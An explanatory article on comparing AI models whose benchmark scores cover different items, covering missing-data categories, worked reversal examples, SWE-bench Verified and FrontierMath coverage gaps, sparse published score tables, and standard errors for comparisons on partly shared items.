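# Comparing AI models that were tested on different parts of a benchmark

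## How two scores on one benchmark come to cover different items

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers compare the scores to decide which model is better. Quite often the models did not all take the same test, though the comparison assumes they did. Some questions may have been lost during a run, two developers may have used different editions of the benchmark, or a developer may never have published a result.

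An item is a single question, task or prompt that gets its own mark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls each attempt at an item a "trial" and the logic that marks the attempt a "grader". A model's answers vary from run to run, so evaluators often run several trials of each item.

The headline score is usually the share of items that the model got right. If the model passes k of a benchmark's N items, its score is k/N. When results exist for only m of the items, the reported score is k/m, where k now counts passes among those m. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses separate symbols for a model's true score on the full set and its sample score on the items with results. The sample score is an estimate of the true score and can be inaccurate.

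A harness is the software that gives a model instructions and tools, runs the benchmark items, records and grades the answers, and adds up the results. Anthropic calls this the evaluation harness, to distinguish it from the agent harness (or scaffold), which lets a model take actions over many steps. People often use "harness" for both, along with the prompts and time limits. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, looked at four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The libraries used different prompts and had three different default settings for the randomness of the answers. Such differences can change a score even when every item counts. A harness's time limits and its handling of errors also determine which items count.

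### Where the gaps arise

Benchmark results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Some cells hold a pass or a fail, and others are empty. Coverage is the share of cells that are filled or, for a single model, the share of items on which it has a score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* is such a table for a well-known set of very hard expert questions. It has 19 models and 1,792 items, and 39% of its cells are filled. The lab ranks all 19 models by mean accuracy.

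Evaluators may drop an item from a benchmark because it is broken. Anthropic describes a coding task that asked for a script without naming a file path, while the tests looked for the script at a specific path, so a model could follow the instructions and still fail. When a strong model fails an item in every one of many trials, Anthropic advises checking the item for faults before concluding that the model lacks the ability. Removing a broken item is sensible, but if the evaluator removes it from one model's run and leaves it in another's, the two scores no longer cover the same items.

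Other items are left out of a score for practical reasons. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure problems. A request can also time out, hit a cap on the number of calls, or return an empty response. If a second model grades the answers, it may refuse to grade some of them.

The evaluator then has to rerun the item with the missing result, count it as a failure, or leave it out of the total. Epoch AI has used more than one rule. When it compared companies that host open models, it retried each failed request up to three times before scoring it as a failure, but for its public results it normally keeps retrying until no errors remain.

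A model may also be unable to process some items. Scale Labs, which helped build *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports on its leaderboard that 14% of the questions require reading a diagram or figure. A text-only model therefore cannot properly attempt about 350 of the 2,500 questions. Scale Labs keeps text-only models off its main table and lists their scores on the text-only questions separately. Some other leaderboards mix full-set and text-only scores, which is partly why Zoom AI created its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*.

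A benchmark's questions also change between editions, which often share one name. Humanity's Last Exam began with 2,700 public questions. In April 2025 its makers settled on 2,500 after removing errors and questions that a web search could easily answer, and adding some replacements from a reserve pool. The later edition is therefore not a subset of the earlier one. On September 17, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, one of the exam's makers, released a version of HLE-Rolling, a continually updated fork in which harder questions replace some easy ones. The same model should be expected to score lower after that substitution.

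To remove searchable questions, the makers flagged any question that a model with search tools got right and a model without them got wrong, and a human then checked it. This screening is defensible as quality control, but it used particular products, so the answers of a few named models helped determine which questions in an edition all other models would face.

At the largest scale, whole benchmarks are missing from a suite, a group of benchmarks reported together, often as one average. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) lists ordinary causes, including the cost of running a model, private in-house data, limited computing power and mistakes in data collection. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a study of public benchmark scores, notes that popular models on popular benchmarks are overrepresented. Gaps at this level are also harder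 to work with, because published results often give one number per benchmark and no item results. Readers can compare two models on the benchmarks they share, but usually cannot tell whether a missing test was never run or its result was withheld.

### A reversal with 100 items

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy items and 50 hard ones. Model A solves 45 of the easy items and 20 of the hard ones, for a score of 65%. Model B does worse on both kinds, solving 40 easy items and 15 hard ones, for a score of 55%.

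Now suppose B's run loses 30 of the hard items, 9 of which B would have solved. B keeps its 40 easy passes and 6 hard ones, and the evaluator divides by the 70 remaining items.

| Run | Easy items solved | Hard items solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all items | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 65 of 100 (65.0%) |
| B, all items | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 55 of 100 (55.0%) |
| B, after losing 30 hard items | 40 of 50 | 6 of 20 | 46 of 70 (65.7%) |
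| A, on the same 70 items | 45 of 50 | 8 of 20 | 53 of 70 (75.7%) |

B now scores 65.7% and A scores 65%, so a table that shows only percentages ranks B first, even though B has not answered any more questions correctly. Hard items made up half of the full benchmark but only 29% of the items B was marked on, and that difference alone raises B's score by more than ten points. More generally, Kang (2026) states in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* that a plain average is unbiased only if every model has a result on every item, or if the missing results are unrelated to item difficulty.

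B's score depends on how the evaluator handles the 30 lost items. B would have scored 46% if the evaluator had counted them as failures, and 55% if the evaluator had run them again.

The obvious remedy is a paired comparison, which scores the two models only on the items that both attempted. On those 70 items A leads by 53 to 46, so the order is right again. The lead is ten points, as it was on the full benchmark, but that is partly luck. In this example A leads by ten points on both easy and hard items, so any mixture of the two gives the same gap. If A's advantage lay mostly in the hard items, a shared set with few hard items would understate it. A's 75.7% on the shared items also can't be compared fairly with a third model's score on all 100.

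An evaluator who has labelled the items as easy or hard can also recover B's full score. B passed 80% of the easy items and 30% of the remaining hard ones, so weighting the two groups equally, as in the full benchmark, gives 55%. This works because B's pass rate on the remaining hard items (6 of 20) is the same as it would have been on the missing ones (9 of 30). Whether the two rates would be similar in a real run depends on why the items went missing.

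### Reasons for a missing result

Statisticians have a standard way to sort these reasons, which goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), where Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data go missing. The modern version has three categories. The name of one, "missing completely at random", came later, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's paper did not mention it. The definitions concern how likely the actual pattern of gaps was, given a hypothetical complete score table that includes the results nobody saw.

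Results are *missing completely at random* if the pattern of missing results would be equally likely whatever the complete table contained. The textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. A benchmark equivalent is a server fault that loses one request in twenty, regardless of which item the request carried. This makes a score noisier but doesn't raise or lower it on average.

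Results are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing results themselves once the analyst has accounted for the observed data. If M is the pattern of gaps and Y is the complete data, including known facts about the items, the condition is that Pr(M | Y) is the same for any two versions of Y that agree on everything observed. (Seaman and colleagues add that some authors require this only for the pattern that actually occurred and others for every pattern that could have.) The 100-item example fits if an evaluator who was short of money skipped 30 items chosen at random from those labelled hard. The label affects an item's chance of being skipped, but that chance is the same for every hard item.

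Text-only models have no scores on items that need an image. These scores technically count as missing at random, because we know which items need an image. But reweighting can't correct for the gap, because the model has no image-item scores to reweight. Such data can therefore support a comparison only on text items.

Results are *missing not at random* if, even after accounting for all the known facts, the chance that a result is missing depends on what it would have been. Suppose the harness has a time limit, B tends to run out of time on problems it cannot solve, and the evaluator drops those items. On the same benchmark, B's run again loses 30 hard items, but this time B would have failed all of them. B keeps all 55 of its passes and scores 55 of 70, or 78.6%. If A would have solved 12 of the dropped items, as before, A has 53 of the remaining 70. B now leads on the shared items too,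 although A is still ten points better on the full benchmark.

So a shared-item comparison repairs some of this and not the rest:

- When results are missing completely at random, there is no bias to repair, though using the same items for both models removes the chance that one of them drew an easier set.
- When results are missing at random because of a known property of the items, the comparison is fair for the items that remain. Saying something about the full benchmark takes the extra step of reweighting.
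- When results are missing not at random, the comparison can keep the error or, as with the time limit, give it a false air of fairness.

This last category includes selective omission, where somebody leaves out a result because of what the score was or was likely to be. The clearest case is a developer who withholds a poor score. The category can also apply when nobody has cheated.

The cause of a gap can be hard to classify. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulated all three kinds of gap in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. They grouped safety refusals, where a model declines to answer, with slow connections and exceeded rate limits as failures that occur completely at random. But they also cited items that trigger safety mechanisms as a reason to simulate gaps that are not random, which they did by deleting every wrong answer to certain items.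 The second treatment of refusals seems more accurate, since a refusal is normally related to the item's content.

The observed scores alone cannot show whether the gaps fall in the second category or the third, because the evidence that would distinguish the two is in the missing scores. The textbook advice is to find out more about what caused the gaps and to check how much the answer changes under different assumptions. Benchmark evaluators can also run the missing items again, an option survey researchers seldom have.

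*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a paper on a test of literary and linguistic analysis, notes that comparing models only on the questions they all answered discards a good answer whenever another model left that question blank or refused it. This loss occurs even when the gaps are innocent. Adding a model can shrink the common set but never enlarge it, so one model that refuses many questions may determine which ones are used to compare all the others.

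### Confidence intervals and rank correlations

A confidence interval is a range around a score, calculated so that if the test were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. Scale Labs uses these intervals to rank models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Models at 46% and 44%, each give or take two points, do not count as different because their intervals overlap.

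The meaning of "the true value" depends on the question. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of benchmark items from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for the wider universe are larger because the benchmark items are then only a sample. Neither kind of interval corrects the bias from a lopsided set of missing items. An ordinary interval around B's 65.7% allows for luck in the 70 items B was marked on, but it is centred on the wrong number.

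A rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. Kendall's version is the share of model pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. Spearman's version is based on how many places each model moves between the two rankings.

If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, one of the ten pairs is reversed, so Kendall's correlation between the rankings is 0.8 and Spearman's is 0.9. Swapping only the bottom two gives the same figures. A ranking from incomplete results can therefore correlate highly with the ranking from full results and still put the wrong model first.

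## Published scores: which items and benchmarks are missing

### SWE-bench Verified: 477, 484, 489 or 500 tasks

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and the text of an issue, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. To mark the answer, the evaluator must rebuild the project as it stood at the time, along with old versions of the software it depends on. This doesn't always work, for instance because some tests need network access, which an evaluator may block to prevent cheating. Several evaluators have therefore left tasks out, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting its own runs, gives the counts.

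| Evaluator and model | Tasks scored | Tasks left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 477 | 23 |
| Epoch AI, all models | 484 | 16 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 |
| Anthropic, later models | 500 | 0 |

Anthropic got back to 500 by repairing the tasks that had not run, so at least some of the gaps were curable.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the model's score as 74.9% and names all 23 omitted tasks, whose solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". That presumably refers to the benchmark's own reference solutions. If so, a model's correct answer might have failed too, and dropping the tasks was fairer than counting them as failures. But the omitted tasks are not an even sample of the benchmark, since 11 of them come from two projects, the plotting library matplotlib and the documentation tool Sphinx.

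*Introducing GPT‑5* says that all of OpenAI's SWE-bench runs use the same 477 tasks. GPT-5's lead over OpenAI's earlier model o3, which scored 69.1%, therefore can't come from an easier set of tasks. GPT-5 did get an extra prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, but OpenAI says this prompt did not help o3. The omitted tasks matter more in comparisons between GPT-5 and other developers' models.

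### Worst-case bounds

One way to handle missing items is to calculate the lowest and highest scores the model could have had on the full benchmark. The lowest assumes that it would have failed every missing item, and the highest assumes that it would have passed them all. If a model passed k of the m items it was scored on, and the full benchmark has N items, the full score lies between k/N and (k + N − m)/N. The difference between these worst-case bounds is the share of items that are missing.

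The bounds hold whatever the reason for the missing items. In the earlier 100-item example, model B passed 46 of 70 items, so its bounds are 46% and 76%, and its true score of 55% lies between them. In the version with a time limit, B passed 55 of 70 items and would have failed all 30 missing ones. Its bounds are then 55% and 85%, and its true score equals the lower bound. Reweighting would not have recovered the true score, because the time limit removed only failures.

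For GPT-5, 74.9% of 477 tasks is about 357.3 passes. (No whole number of passes out of 477 rounds to 74.9%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.) Failing all 23 missing tasks would lower its score on all 500 tasks to 71.5%, and passing them all would raise it to 76.1%. The lower bound is 3.4 points below the published score and the upper bound only 1.2 above it, because when a model passes most tasks, failing all the missing ones changes its score more than passing them all.

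Two days before GPT-5 came out, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.1 with a score of 74.5% on all 500 tasks. This is inside GPT-5's range, so the two published percentages don't show which model would have solved more of the full benchmark. GPT-5 would have needed to pass 16 of the 23 missing tasks to stay ahead. At its pass rate on the other 477, it would have passed about 17. GPT-5 would therefore probably still lead if the missing tasks were of ordinary difficulty for it, but only by about two tasks in 500. Each developer also used its own harness.

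Anyone with task-by-task results for Claude Opus 4.1 could remove the same 23 tasks and compare the models on the remaining 477, because OpenAI named the missing tasks instead of reporting only how many it ran.

Missing tasks may change a score much less than the worst case. Epoch AI checked the effect of its own 16 exclusions on the public results of GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. On a leaderboard that the makers of SWE-bench run, the model scored 59.9% with all tasks included and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. These figures imply that GPT-5 Mini passed about ten of the 16, close to its rate on the other tasks, so excluding them hardly changed its score. The bounds for 16 missing tasks are 3.2 points apart, about thirty times the change that Epoch found.

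This is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one list of exclusions. Epoch also reports that runs on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 excluded tasks at least once, so no run had solved the other five. If a stronger model passed those 11 and 80% of the other 484 tasks, its full score would be 79.6%, and excluding the 16 tasks would raise it by 0.4 points. That difference is very small, but it equals the published gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

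Changes to the harness seem to have mattered more than the missing tasks. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for this benchmark and re-evaluated key models, whose scores rose significantly. Its graph now by default shows only results from the new version.

That same month OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). The most common fault was tests that required details the issue didn't mention, such as the name of a new function, and so rejected working solutions. OpenAI also got models from three developers, including itself, to reproduce fixes or task text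 from memory, a sign that the models had seen some of the tasks in training.

The 82 faulty tasks are more than three times as many as the 23 that OpenAI left out of GPT-5's score. Worst-case bounds give the range in which a model's score on all 500 tasks would lie, faulty marking included, but they don't show how well that score would measure coding ability.

### FrontierMath: 180 problems, then 290

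Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of them (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Epoch had put models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2% (Fortune, 2025). Four months after the announcement, Epoch ran its own test of the released o3, which scored around 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

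OpenAI's and Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores may well cover different problems. Epoch used the February 2025 version, which has 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used the November 2024 version, which has 180. In its notes to an older edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch gives this as one possible reason for the gap between the scores, along with OpenAI using a more powerful scaffold or more computing power per answer. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs and could not say which reason applied.

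A version of the worst-case calculation can test the first explanation. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 problems solved. If the 290 include all 180 older problems, the score on those 180 could be at most 29/180, or 16%, even if every solved problem was an older one. That is still well below 25.2%. On that assumption, the choice of problems cannot explain the whole difference, so something about the model or the way OpenAI ran it must have differed too.

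There is direct evidence for both. Dataconomy quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that o3 reached its score in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning OpenAI let it use a lot of computation per question. Epoch also noted that OpenAI's published results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%. The version OpenAI tested in December was never released. *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate set of reasoning puzzles, calls that early version "o3-preview" and says its run on the puzzles used close to the maximum resources. OpenAI later tuned the public o3 for everyday use and speed.

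In August 2025, OpenAI published another figure for o3 on FrontierMath, 15.8% with a Python tool, in a table for developers that doesn't give the number of problems. A reader can therefore find scores of 25.2%, 15.8% and roughly 10%, which come from at least two versions of the model and probably two sets of problems.

The scores for the smaller model o3-mini are similarly split. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online commentary, compares OpenAI's score of over 32% with the 11% that Epoch measured. OpenAI's score on the hardest tier was over 28%, not far below its overall score. Epoch ran the model with less reasoning effort and found that it did much better on the easiest tier than on the others. A different mix of easy and hard problems would not by itself explain why difficulty affected the scores so much more in Epoch's runs. The commentary emphasizes how each evaluator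 elicited answers from the model, which fits this evidence better.

Gaps of this size also occur when the questions are the same, so not every disagreement between two published scores is a coverage problem. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take three points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but can't identify them because evaluators often don't publish their prompts.

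Outsiders also have little chance of settling the matter for FrontierMath by running the missing problems themselves. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and has the solutions to all but a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Another developer can therefore get a score on the private problems only if Epoch runs the test or OpenAI agrees to share them.

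The problems themselves then changed. On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a second version after an audit had found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* breaks down the changes:

| Part of the benchmark | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The revision changed far more of the benchmark than the drop from 350 problems to 338 suggests, because Epoch corrected 135 faulty problems. A corrected problem is in effect a different item, since an answer that earned a point before June may not earn one now, and an answer that earned none may now earn one.

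Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the revision, while their ranking stayed similar. The errors in the old version therefore had a limited effect on comparisons among models that were all tested on it. Comparing scores from different versions can mislead, because a model with only an old score will tend to look weaker than one tested on the revised version.

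### How full the tables are

In the cases so far, either a small share of a benchmark's items was missing or the benchmark changed between runs. The gaps are far larger across whole benchmarks, where a model may have no score at all.

In 2022, researchers at Stanford introduced HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a project to test many models under the same conditions. They found that models had previously been evaluated on an average of only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and that some prominent models had no scenario in common. They raised the average to 96.0% by running 30 models themselves.

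More recent collections of published scores are still sparse when nobody has tested every model on every benchmark. The largest described here was used for BenchPress, the score-prediction method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. Its compilers, at Microsoft Research, started with a few widely discussed models and went through each one's release post, technical report and other official documents. These usually also include competitors' scores, so the researchers did the same for every newly mentioned model until no new names appeared. They then searched a fixed list of leaderboards for missing scores. By May 2026 they had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 4,493 scores out of a possible 59,408.

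WildScores, the collection in *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026), contains only scores that developers reported. Each row is a configuration, so one model can appear several times with different settings. Lin and Lin first kept only benchmarks with scores for at least 15 configurations, then only configurations with at least five scores. They also removed any score whose sources disagreed by more than five points. For contrast, they used a table from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on a short list of benchmarks.

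| Score table | Models or configurations | Benchmarks | Scores | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, as collected | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| BenchPress, after filtering | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| WildScores | 354 | 148 | 5,371 | 10.3% |
| Artificial Analysis | 605 | 14 | 5,441 | 64.2% |

These percentages depend heavily on which models and benchmarks the compilers kept. The filtered BenchPress table is three times as full as the raw one, mainly because the researchers dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. They also merged near-duplicates. The WildScores figure comes after similar filtering, so the raw developer record is presumably emptier. HELM's 17.9% is for a fixed list of scenarios that its makers considered important, so it is a poor baseline for judging how reporting has changed since 2022.

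Stricter filtering reduces the share of missing scores but leaves many. When BenchPress required at least 20 scores per model and 12 per benchmark, 41 models and 69 benchmarks remained, and more than half of the model-benchmark pairs still had no score.

For somebody who wants to rank models, the more useful number is how many models have scores on the same benchmarks. The researchers looked for the largest complete blocks in their filtered table, in which every model has a score on every benchmark:

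| Benchmarks in the block | Models with a score on all of them |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42 |
| 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 13 | 6 |

Half of the 84 models have scores on the same four benchmarks. Only six have scores on the same 13, which is still just a tenth of the benchmarks in the table. Developers report many results, and the release of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 included 43 rows of them. But developers choose different benchmarks, and their choices change over time, so newer models often have scores on different benchmarks from older ones.

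Benchmarks with similar content often have scores for different models. Lin and Lin paired each benchmark in WildScores with the one whose description was most similar. A median of 36.1% of the configurations with a score on one benchmark in a pair also had a score on the other. When a particular score is missing, readers therefore can't count on finding one from a similar benchmark.

A single developer's table can be nearly complete. OpenAI's August 2025 table covers eight of its own models on 29 tests, and only 14 of the 232 cells (6%) are blank. However, it includes no models from other companies.

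### Filled cells that hide gaps

The 7.6% and 10.3% also count some scores that may not be comparable. Lin and Lin flagged 38 of their 148 benchmarks for unresolved differences in what developers had run. LiveCodeBench, for example, is a coding benchmark that gains new problems over time, so a score reported without a date range could refer to various sets of problems. For other scores, it was unclear which languages or which level of problem the developer had included. The flagged benchmarks hold 1,750 of the 5,371 scores in WildScores, so for about a third of the scores, a reader can't be sure that two models in the same column took the same test.

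When a model had no score on the standard version of a benchmark, the BenchPress researchers sometimes used its score from another version with the same scale. When sources disagreed, they preferred the developer's release post to an outside leaderboard, although they acknowledge that developers' own scores may be too favourable. They give inconsistent figures for how many scores came from the model's own developer, about half in one place and roughly four in five in another.

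Their defence is that they want to predict a model's score roughly, and that a single controlled setting would have left too few scores to work with. That is reasonable for a prediction to within a few points, but it is a weak basis for deciding which of two close models is better, since they report that changing the harness can move a score by more than five points.

Worst-case bounds are too wide to be much help when this many scores are missing. The average model in the filtered BenchPress table has scores on 31 of 133 benchmarks. If its mean on those is 70%, its mean on the full suite could be anywhere from 16% to 93%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the missing scores relate to the known ones, which methods for filling empty cells provide.

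### Why a cell is empty

Published results rarely include the reason a score is missing. In OpenAI's table of its own models, o3 and o4-mini have dashes on two tests with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), while the other six models have scores. The inputs were probably longer than o3 and o4-mini could accept. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, has a dash on SWE-bench Verified, where the next larger model scored 23.6%. OpenAI doesn't explain any of these dashes. It may have decided that testing nano wasn't worthwhile, or it may have run the test and decided not to publish the result.

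Developers sometimes explain why a score is missing. OpenAI models released after February 2026 may have no SWE-bench Verified score because OpenAI had publicly abandoned the benchmark. Without that announcement, readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI was withholding a bad result. A public explanation doesn't rule out other motives, but OpenAI published enough of its audit for others to judge its argument.

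A dash at least shows that a test exists and that one model has no score on it. If a developer runs a benchmark but leaves it out of the announcement, there is no dash, and readers can see the gap only when someone compiles a table of many developers' results. Even then, the blank may only mean that the benchmark did not exist when the model came out.

Lin and Lin call the reporting process in WildScores "unidentified" and warn that the unreported results may follow a different pattern from the reported ones. Finding out whether developers deliberately omit poor scores requires other evidence, such as scores that outsiders obtain later.

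## The statistics of comparing two scores on few or different items

If a server fault or a tight budget removes items from a score table at random, neither model has an advantage on average. The worse model can still score higher by chance, and this is more likely when the models share few items. Statisticians measure this chance variation with the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

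### Two questions behind one error bar

A score depends on luck in two ways. A model may solve an item on one trial and fail it on the next, and the benchmark's makers could have written other, equally suitable items. Much of the recent work on error bars for language models starts from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which writes the score on item i as s_i = x_i + ε_i. Here x_i is the model's average score on the item over many trials, and ε_i is the luck of a single trial. With one trial on each of n items, the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error) is

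(Var(x) + average variance of ε) / n.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise.

The parts that belong in the error bar depend on which of NIST's two accuracies the evaluator wants to know. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the fixed set of items. Because those items will not change, its error bar includes only the prediction noise. The error bar for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider universe of items, includes both parts.

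An example from Miller's paper shows how far apart the two error bars can be. If a model's chance of solving an item is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and the average variance of ε is 1/6. For 100 such items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Standard error | 1 trial per item | 10 trials per item |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy on these 100 items | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| For accuracy on all items of this kind | 5.0 | 3.2 |
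| If every answer counts as a separate item | 5.0 | 1.6 |

More trials can keep shrinking the first figure toward zero, but the second can't fall below 2.9 because there are still only 100 items. The last row shows the common mistake of treating ten answers to each of 100 items as 1,000 independent results. The resulting error bar is too wide for the fixed set and half as wide as it should be for the population. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites the same error in repeated runs of coding problems, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

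*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full NIST study by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), tested the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the usual error bar, computed from the spread of scores across items, was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For these pairs, there is good evidence that one model is better on the benchmark's 198 questions, but not enough to conclude that it would be better on another 198 questions of the same kind.

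The study's own method is a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates an underlying ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. For generalized accuracy, its scores were similar to those from plain averaging, but its intervals were narrower. The method requires extra assumptions about the data, such as the shape of that distribution, and the narrower intervals are trustworthy only if those assumptions roughly hold.

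The method also separates the two kinds of noise, variation between questions and variation between trials. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. Their results varied less between trials on the table task than on the logic task, but more between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain relatively more from extra questions on the table task and from extra trials on the logic task.

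Wang argues that the fixed-set question is the right one only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Most people choosing between models do want to know about the wider population. But missing items leave open what a model would have scored on the full benchmark, which is a fixed set. The wider population is also hypothetical. Nobody picked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified at random from all programming work, so even the wider interval accounts only for chance in the choice of similar tasks.

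### A random part of a fixed benchmark

When an evaluator runs a random part of a benchmark, the score is an estimate of the score on the whole, and it becomes exact once the part is the whole. (This takes each item's result as fixed and so leaves out prediction noise.) The ordinary standard error ignores this. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, gives the necessary correction. For k of N items, one multiplies the standard deviation of the item results by

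√((N − k) / (k(N − 1))).

For a model that passes 70% of items, that standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.458. If the evaluator runs 100 of 500 items, the correction lowers the standard error from 4.6 points to 4.1, a reduction of about a tenth. If the evaluator runs 400 of the 500, the correction lowers it by more than half, from 2.3 points to 1.0.

The same formula shows that leaving out a few tasks at random adds little uncertainty to a score. If the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified had been chosen at random, GPT-5's 74.9% on the other 477 would have a standard error of 0.4 points as an estimate of its score on all 500. The 95% interval would run from about 74.1% to 75.7%, compared with worst-case bounds of 71.5% and 76.1%. However, nearly half of the 23 omitted tasks came from two projects, so the interval may be too narrow.

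The correction doesn't apply to the wider population, because even a complete benchmark is only a sample of it. *CELEUS* (2026) treats the two errors separately. It builds an interval for the score on the whole pool of items, then widens it to account for the pool being a sample. For scores between 0 and 1, the widening at 95% confidence is √(ln(40) / (2N)), where N is the size of the pool, and it doesn't depend on how many items the evaluator ran. The widening is 6.1 points for a pool of 500 and 1.4 for a pool of 10,000. This bound is cautious and holds for any pattern of scores. The usual approximation gives about four points for a model that scores 70% on 500 items.

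### When two models share some of their items

Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. Suppose model A has results on n_A items and model B on n_B, with n_AB items in common. Let v_A and v_B be the variances of the models' results on a single item, and c_AB the covariance of their results on the same item, which is positive when both tend to pass and fail the same items.

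The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Each score is an average, so the variances are v_A/n_A and v_B/n_B. The covariance of two averages is the sum of the covariances between every result of A and every result of B, divided by n_A·n_B. If the items are independent draws, A's result on one item is unrelated to B's result on another. Only the n_AB shared items contribute, which gives

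Var = v_A/n_A + v_B/n_B − 2·n_AB·c_AB / (n_A·n_B).

Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) derive a more general version of this formula in *CollabEval*, for a method that also uses predictions of the missing results. Without the predictions, their formula reduces to this one.

Suppose each model has results on 100 items, both pass 70% on average, and their results on the same item have a correlation of 0.6. Then v is 0.21 for both models and c_AB is 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.126. The figures below are in percentage points. The last column assumes 80% statistical power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors.

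| Shared items | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | ± 8.0 | 11.5 |
| 50 | 5.4 | ± 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 0 | 6.5 | ± 12.7 | 18.2 |

Two models tested on entirely separate items would need 250 items each to match the precision of 100 shared ones.

When half the items are shared, the evaluator could also compare the models on only the 50 shared items. The standard error is then 5.8 points, slightly worse than the 5.4 from using all the items. But if both models have the same number of items and share a fraction f of them, using only the shared items gives the smaller error whenever the correlation exceeds 1/(1 + f), which is two thirds in this case. Keeping the unshared items helps only a little at best, and only if items were assigned to the models at random. In the 100-item example at the start, A's 30 unshared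 items were all hard, and including them in its score ranked the worse model first.

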